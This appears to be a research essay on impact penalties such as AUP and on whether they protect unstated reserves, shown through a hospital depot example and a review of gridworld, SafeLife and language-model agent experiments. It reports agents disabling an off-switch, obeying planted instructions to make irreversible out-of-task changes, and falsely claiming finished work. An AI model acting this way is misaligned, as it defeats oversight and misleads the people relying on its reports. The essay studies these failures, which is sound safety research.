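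The designer wants a useful plan to appear well before any catastrophic one. TurnTrout gives a condition that guarantees this when utility lies between 0 and 1. Let k be the impact of the smallest catastrophe divided by that of the largest reasonable plan, and let d be the difference in utility between the best and worst reasonable plans. Then the value of R at which a catastrophe can first appear is at least k · d times the value by which a reasonable plan has appeared. If catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans and d is 0.3, this multiple is at least 3. The designer needs only rough bounds on these numbers and doesn't have to list every plan.

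That margin is relative, so it doesn't give a starting value for R. An initial R of 1 could already be far too high. TurnTrout suggests starting with the impact of something tiny, such as making one paperclip, and increasing R from there. *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, an earlier post on AUP, reported experimental support for raising an impact budget in steps. The experiments were in small grid worlds, where an observer can see a side effect as soon as it happens.

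The method depends on catastrophic plans having much more impact than useful ones. This is plausible for a plan to seize control of a factory or a country, which would change the agent's ability to do almost anything, but much less plausible for a plan that uses up slack. Suppose the change of supplier is worth 0.3 and has an impact of 0.01. By the one-step measure, emptying the reserve has an impact of 0.001, so k is 0.1 and the guarantee gives no protection. As the designer lowers λ, the system starts emptying the reserve at 50, before it makes the useful change of supplier at 30.

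The designer would probably not recognise it as harmful, because the first visible effect of lowering λ to just under 50 is a smaller storage bill, which is the kind of result the designer has been waiting for. The ward runs as before, so the designer stops tuning.

With the 1,000-day rollout, the order reverses. If the impact of changing the supplier is still 0.01, k is 63 and the guaranteed factor is about 19. The actual gap is larger, because the supplier change appears at 30 and the empty shelf only at 0.08. TurnTrout's assumption can hold for slack, but only if the measure captures what the slack is for.

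A hard limit on impact wouldn't avoid the problem. In the depot, a limit that allowed the supplier change, with an impact of 0.01, would also allow emptying the shelf, with an impact of 0.001. Donald Hobson proposed a hard limit in a comment on the post, arguing that a plan with enormous utility could outweigh any scaled penalty. TurnTrout replied that utility in the model can't exceed 1.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method that tunes the strength of an AUP-style penalty from observed violations, so someone must be able to label them. A person who could label an empty shelf as a violation would already know that the reserve mattered.

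### The 2019 debate about impact measures

Some researchers doubted that better tuning or measurement would be enough. In 2019 Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner but wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Turner responded by asking other researchers to explain such pessimism, in a discussion titled *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*.

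In several answers, contributors argued that impact can't be separated from values. One pointed out that dividing a problem in two helps only if neither part depends on the other. Minimising side effects would also minimise good ones, and it is hard to say which consequences count as side effects. Another noted that switching on any important computer changes the weather and who meets whom. To ignore such changes, an impact measure would need to describe the world much as people do when they judge outcomes. Learning that description might take as much human input as learning people's values, which would make the penalty unnecessary.

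Rohin Shah objected that it is hard to design an impact measure that doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe, and still leaves the AI able to do useful work. Shah expected a strong tradeoff between the first two aims and the third. In the storeroom, for example, a system that keeps both lots is safe and value-neutral but useless, while one that clears only the expired goods needs some information about what the hospital wants.

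Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, accepted much of this. She thought a measure might not be able to be both useful and fully neutral, because most changes, such as those in the positions of air molecules, don't matter to anyone. But she didn't think neutrality was important. An impact measure is worthwhile if it is easier to design than a full account of human values, and she expected a broad sample of things people care about might be enough. She thought RLSP plausibly met this standard already.

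Her reply works fairly well for the depot, because "ward supplied" is a single goal and far easier to write down than everything a hospital values. That goal also distinguishes the expired goods from the reserve. Her reply is weaker for slack that nobody connects with a goal, such as the nurse's free Tuesday afternoons. RLSP misses slack that exists by accident.

Another contributor thought that AUP aims only to prevent catastrophic side effects. An AI that avoided only catastrophes could still do lesser harm, so people couldn't safely use it for ordinary goals such as inventing a better product. The loss of unstated slack is usually a lesser harm of this kind. Closing one ward is a grave loss for a hospital but far less severe than an AI takeover, so a λ that prevents a takeover could easily permit the closure.

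Turner's question also included a quote from Paul Christiano, who expected things to go wrong through gradual drift. Christiano described a world that changes faster and faster while people understand less of it and come to depend on AI to get anywhere. He asked in what sense the terrible outcomes would involve more impact than the intended ones. Slack can disappear gradually too, through many cuts that each look like an improvement.

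Christiano allowed that low impact makes sense for people who have decided against transforming the world and fear doing so by accident. He thought humanity as a whole was unlikely to be in that position, but a hospital with a purchasing system is close to it, because it wants a lower bill and otherwise the same wards. The inaction baseline also partly addresses drift, since many small cuts count as much as one large one.

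Even then, a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. If the hospital has 20 similar wards and emptying one reserve is worth more than its penalty, emptying the other 19 may be worthwhile too. When the penalty just adds up the damage ward by ward, the next cut is never ruled out, however many came before it.

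## What the experiments show, from gridworlds to language-model agents

The doubts about penalty strength rest mostly on arithmetic about one depot. Researchers have also run experiments, first in small simulated worlds and later with language-model agents. Some tested an impact penalty, while others only measured what agents did without one.

To test whether impact penalties protect slack, an experiment must include something that people can restore and that goes unused until a shock occurs. A vase is a poor substitute for slack because a broken one can't be repaired and the damage is immediately visible.

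### Gridworlds with permanent damage

A gridworld is a board of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of these worlds, none larger than 10 by 10, to isolate different safety problems. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that scores what the designers really want.

In the side-effects world, a box blocks the agent's way, and the agent can push it but not pull it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways, so the agent can still push it back. The hidden function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a continuous wall.

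Leike and colleagues ran two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the whole set of gridworlds. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but scored badly on the hidden measure in worlds where it differs from the reward. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither agent had a mechanism for avoiding side effects. The experiment didn't test an impact penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues then tested relative reachability in the box world and in two worlds with conveyor belts, one carrying sushi to a customer and the other carrying a vase to where it would break. They ran each version of the penalty 20 times and scaled the hidden score so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one. With a discount factor of 0.99, relative reachability scored as follows.

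| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | High | High | High |
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |

Only the box world shows a penalty preventing harm that the agent would otherwise do. In the other two, an agent without a penalty already behaves well most of the time, and adding a penalty can cause harm by leading the agent to snatch the sushi or put the rescued vase back on the belt.

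Two kinds of penalty did well in all three worlds. One combined the stepwise baseline with either relative reachability or AUP's measure. The other combined the inaction baseline with relative reachability at a discount factor of 1. In the depot, the stepwise baseline penalizes the empty shelf only on the day the system clears it. The undiscounted version would add almost no penalty for the empty shelf, because the system can refill it, but it would keep adding penalties after the ward closed. Its expected total penalty is about 50, nearly the same as for the discounted version. In theory, then, the undiscounted version passes the gridworld tests and also gives the reserve substantial protection.

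The experiments can't confirm this. Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability assuming that every action has only one possible outcome, so their method could not represent a delivery that fails one day in 1,000.

For each penalty and each world, they also tried eight penalty strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the highest hidden performance score. The results therefore show how well a penalty can work when somebody can measure the harm and tune against it. A hospital couldn't tune a penalty this way to protect a buffer that nobody has mentioned, because it would have no performance score that accounts for the buffer.

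### AUP's five worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. An agent scored 1 for completing its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, a loss it couldn't observe. By default the agents had 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67.

The simplest version of AUP learns by trial and error, without a model of the world, and looks one step ahead. Turner and colleagues trained it for 6,000 episodes and averaged its performance over 50 trials. The full version plans with a perfect model and uses nine-step rollouts.

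| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP without a model | Full AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

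The model-free version needed only five random auxiliary rewards to do well. It still failed the off-switch test because it looks only one step ahead, and adding more rewards would not have fixed that. Relative reachability failed the same test because it ignores gains, such as avoiding shutdown.

The off-switch world, which Turner and colleagues call Correction, is the closest of the five to the depot. The one-step penalty is far too small in both. Nine-step rollouts solve the problem in Correction because the shutdown is certain and only two steps away, whereas a failed delivery in the depot is uncertain and further off.

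In a later paper, Turner's group wrote that these worlds were easy because they had dozens of states, one side effect per level, immediate effects and no randomness. Without randomness, a reserve against chance events has no value, so none of the five worlds could have shown whether AUP protects such a reserve.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offered a harder test. It adds an agent to Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for a task such as building patterns of grey cells in marked areas or removing red cells. The board also has green cells, but the reward doesn't depend on them. At the time, Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds this large and changeable.

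About six months later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife. Random rewards over billions of states would have been too hard to learn, so they used a single auxiliary reward that required no knowledge of the task. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress each view of the board into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty.

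Side effects were measured by how much the positions of the green cells at the end of an episode differed from what they would have been without the agent. This table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher than PPO's | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% of PPO's |
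| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower than PPO's | 63% of PPO's |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's |

This is the best experimental evidence for impact penalties. AUP reduced the damage in all four tasks, even though nobody told the agent about green cells and the auxiliary reward came from random exploration. Turner later said the result showed that AUP scales to complex environments without sacrificing performance on the intended task. That slightly overstates the result, given the lower reward in the third task.

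A simpler method, which penalized the agent for any departure from the starting state, led to less damage than AUP in the second and third tasks but also less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward under this penalty, because the board kept changing regardless of what the agent did. A hospital storeroom also changes every day, so this result favours AUP over a penalty that simply counts what has moved.

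The useful range of λ was narrow. Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually during training, ending at 0.1 by default. Ending at 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher final values it stopped moving entirely. These numbers aren't comparable with the 0.67 used in the gridworlds, because the SafeLife version leaves out the scaling term. Adding auxiliary rewards didn't help the way it had in the gridworlds. When the agent trained on a wider variety of boards, side effects tended to increase, though even AUP's worst settings did less damage than PPO.

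The green cells resemble unstated slack in that the reward leaves them out and the agent can gain by damaging them. But nothing in the game ever draws on them. SafeLife also scores them only at the end of an episode, so an agent could clear a green pattern at the start, rebuild it just before the end, and still get a perfect score. If the pattern were a reserve, the people relying on it would be unprotected for almost the whole episode.

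Turner and colleagues also prove that AUP penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. They present this as an advantage, because a robot should be free to pace around a factory. The same proof covers drawing on a refillable reserve, which is consistent with the tiny one-step penalty in the depot.

### Agents that have to keep a stock alive

Other experiments give the agent a resource it can use up. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) extended the 2017 gridworlds with tests of this kind. In one, food grows back, but more slowly when little is left and not at all once it is gone. The agent earns reward for eating, so it loses future reward if it eats too fast.

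Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms, in nine configurations, for about a million steps each. When the layout of the board varied, the best configuration scored 4.67 and the others scored less than 2. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, scored 1.05 in a single trial. An agent that moved at random scored 9.04, because it took so long to find any food that the food had time to spread across the board.

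The random agent preserved the food stock because it was bad at using it. This fits the argument that serious damage can require competence, although the trained agents were competent enough to find the food but not to ration it. A rule-following agent that Pihlakas wrote by hand did even worse, at 0.64, because its rules covered eating and hunger but not how fast food grows back.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested language models on similar problems in text, putting groups of agents in charge of a shared fishery, a shared pasture or a limit on pollution for up to 12 simulated months. No model sustained the resource in all five runs of all three scenarios. Smaller models, such as Llama-3-8B, never got past the first month. Larger models, such as GPT-4o, lasted longer and did best with the fishery, perhaps because it requires tracking only the number of fish, while the pasture involves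 both grass and sheep.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the other agents and the map. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini received only a few numbers and the reward for each action, over 100 steps. Both could usually hold one fluctuating quantity near a target. With two quantities, they often started well and then pushed one far past its target while neglecting the other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added by 5 units at almost every step, and one quantity ended up nearly 11,000 above its target. When the task was to divide a limited supply between two goals, a hint about balance improved the results considerably but didn't eliminate the failures.

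These were small models even for 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about current agents. But leading models still had trouble with long tasks in 2026. *YC-Bench* (2026) had 12 of them run a simulated company, and only three increased its starting capital. Failure to spot hostile clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies. Models often worked out a good strategy and then didn't follow it. Those that used a scratchpad more for notes tended to succeed.

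A company's cash is a buffer that can sit unused in good months, be restored by later profits, and cover losses from a bad client. But the benchmark also measures success by capital, so keeping cash is part of the stated goal. The agents also had a reason to preserve the food and the fish, since an agent that uses them up loses its own future reward. These experiments measured whether agents could maintain a stock they had been given a reason to keep, and none tested an impact penalty.

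A penalty might do better in these worlds than in the depot. Eating a piece of food that soon grows back barely changes which states the agent can reach, but eating the last piece permanently rules out every state with food in it, so relative reachability would penalise it heavily. These measures were built to detect collapses that nobody can undo. The ward's reserve never collapses in this way, because the system can buy another 40 units at any time until the ward closes.

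### Side effects in current agents

Most recent tests of side effects involve language models that use software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects at evaluation time. ToolEmu replaces real tools with a language model that imitates them, so researchers can find risky actions without real consequences. Developers can also add a guard such as POLAR, which blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse. POLAR would still let a purchasing system empty a shelf that it can refill tomorrow.

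Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured how agents behave when their surroundings are less tidy than in ordinary tests. Their benchmark, BACKDROP, uses a simulated set of nine apps for things like email and payments. It takes 618 tasks and adds up to four hazards to each:

- somebody other than the user asks for a change to the task;
- a record contains an instruction to do something unrelated;
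- a text asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't need;
- an action returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it took effect.

Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% without hazards to 31.3% with all of them. Even the highest rate without hazards, Claude Fable 5.1's 96.6%, fell to 56.0%. Two of the measurements directly concern side effects.

| Behaviour | No hazards | Request for a change in another app | All hazards |
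|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to change an app outside the task | 0.5% of runs | 24.5% | 17.9% |
| Caused an irreversible effect outside the task | 1.5% of runs | 25.2% | 20.0% |

The models rarely did permanent damage outside their task on their own, but they did so far more often when text in their environment asked them to. This looks more like misplaced obedience than like an optimizer seeking spare resources. The problem isn't disappearing as models become more capable, since the more capable models lost a larger share of their successes when the text requested a change in another app.

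Neither measurement would count the loss of the ward's reserve, because the loss falls within the purchasing system's task and looks reversible, as it would in DelegationBench.

The ambiguous error is closer to how buffers disappear in practice. If a purchasing agent gets this error on a refill order and doesn't check whether the order went through, the ward could end up with two refills or none. When Lia and Dipta added only this hazard, agents mishandled it in 49.7% of runs, an upper bound because the graders couldn't always observe what had happened. About 41% of those runs produced a duplicate effect, and in about half the app refused the repeated action.

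Agents also claimed success on unfinished tasks or claimed actions they hadn't taken. The share of runs with such false reports rose from 27.4% without hazards to 61.4% with all four. A hospital that relied on the system's reports to know whether the shelf was full could go a long time without noticing a shortage.

BACKDROP doesn't show whether an agent would give up something to prevent harm. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests this by showing a model an animal in its path and what it would have to give up to avoid it. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, so their willingness to give something up depended on what was at risk. Keeping a reserve also means giving something up, and a system that sees no value in 40 idle units has no reason to do so. But *HarvestBench* shows the model the possible harm, and the depot contains no information about the ward.

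### Penalties on language-model agents

Few of the recent experiments add a penalty. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another at the expense of an absent team. Without a penalty, 43.9% of the favours in its trap scenarios harmed that team. A penalty on harmful favours lowered this to 24.1%, but it also lowered the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. The success rate of the agents that asked for help fell by the same amount.

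The absent team resembles the ward staff, who depend on stock that somebody else manages. However, the designers chose in advance to penalise harm to that team, not change in general, so the result doesn't show that agents would protect something the designers had overlooked.

The same work tried automatic feedback that told agents when their earlier edits had broken a test. The results suggest that this can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. The feedback works because broken code fails a test soon after the edit. It would rarely detect lost slack such as an empty shelf, which passes every check on 999 mornings out of 1,000.

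Overman and Bayati tested a penalty modelled on AUP. Weaker language models score each action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty measures how far the scores differ. In a text-based adventure game, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% while the reward stayed about the same. A stricter target reduced violations to 6.2% but also reduced the reward by about a quarter.

Their method adjusts λ after every action:

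new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designer will accept, η is the step size, and the loss is zero if nobody observes a violation. Every action without an observed violation therefore lowers λ by ηα. In the adventure game, η was 0.1 and the strictest α was 0.05, so at that setting λ fell by 0.005 after each such action.

If a purchasing system used these settings and only a closed ward counted as a violation, a λ of 0.5 would fall to zero after 100 days without a violation. There is about a 90% chance that no delivery fails in that time, so the penalty would usually be gone before a failure showed it was needed. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method suits long-run violation rates better than extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend combining it with monitoring for such catastrophes.

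### What a test of slack would need

None of these experiments tests an impact penalty in a setting where the objective leaves out a reserve and a chance event makes people need that reserve. Most are too short for such an event to occur. The next table applies the depot's failure rate, 1 in 1,000 per step, to the length of each experiment.

| Experiment | Tested an impact penalty? | Steps in a run | Chance of at least one failure |
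|---|---|---|---|
| AUP in gridworlds, Turner and colleagues | Yes | Up to 20 | 2% |
| AUP in SafeLife, Turner and colleagues | Yes | About 780 in one task | 54% |
| Adventure game, Overman and Bayati | Yes, with labelled harms | 100 | 10% |
| Regrowing food, Pihlakas | No | 400 | 33% |
| Shared resources, *Cooperate or Collapse* | No | Up to 12 | 1% |
| BACKDROP, Lia and Dipta | No | Up to 70 | 7% |

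A designer could shorten the test by making delivery failures common. If one delivery in 10 failed, a ward without a reserve would have an 88% chance of closing within 20 days, which is short enough for a gridworld. But common failures would also make the penalty look more effective than it is. By the one-step AUP measure, clearing the shelf would incur a penalty of about 0.1 instead of 0.001. With the saving worth 0.05, a λ of 0.5 would be enough to protect the reserve, compared with the 50 needed in the original example. AUP could therefore pass the short test at its default λ of 0.67 and still let the system empty a real ward's shelf.

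A fairer test would keep failures rare, simulate 1,000 days and give the system instructions that never mention the reserve. If the system emptied the shelf at the start of every run, about 13 of 20 runs would end with a closed ward, enough to detect a large effect from a penalty. Those 20 runs would require at most 20,000 daily decisions, a small number compared with the 202,290 runs that Lia and Dipta carried out for BACKDROP.
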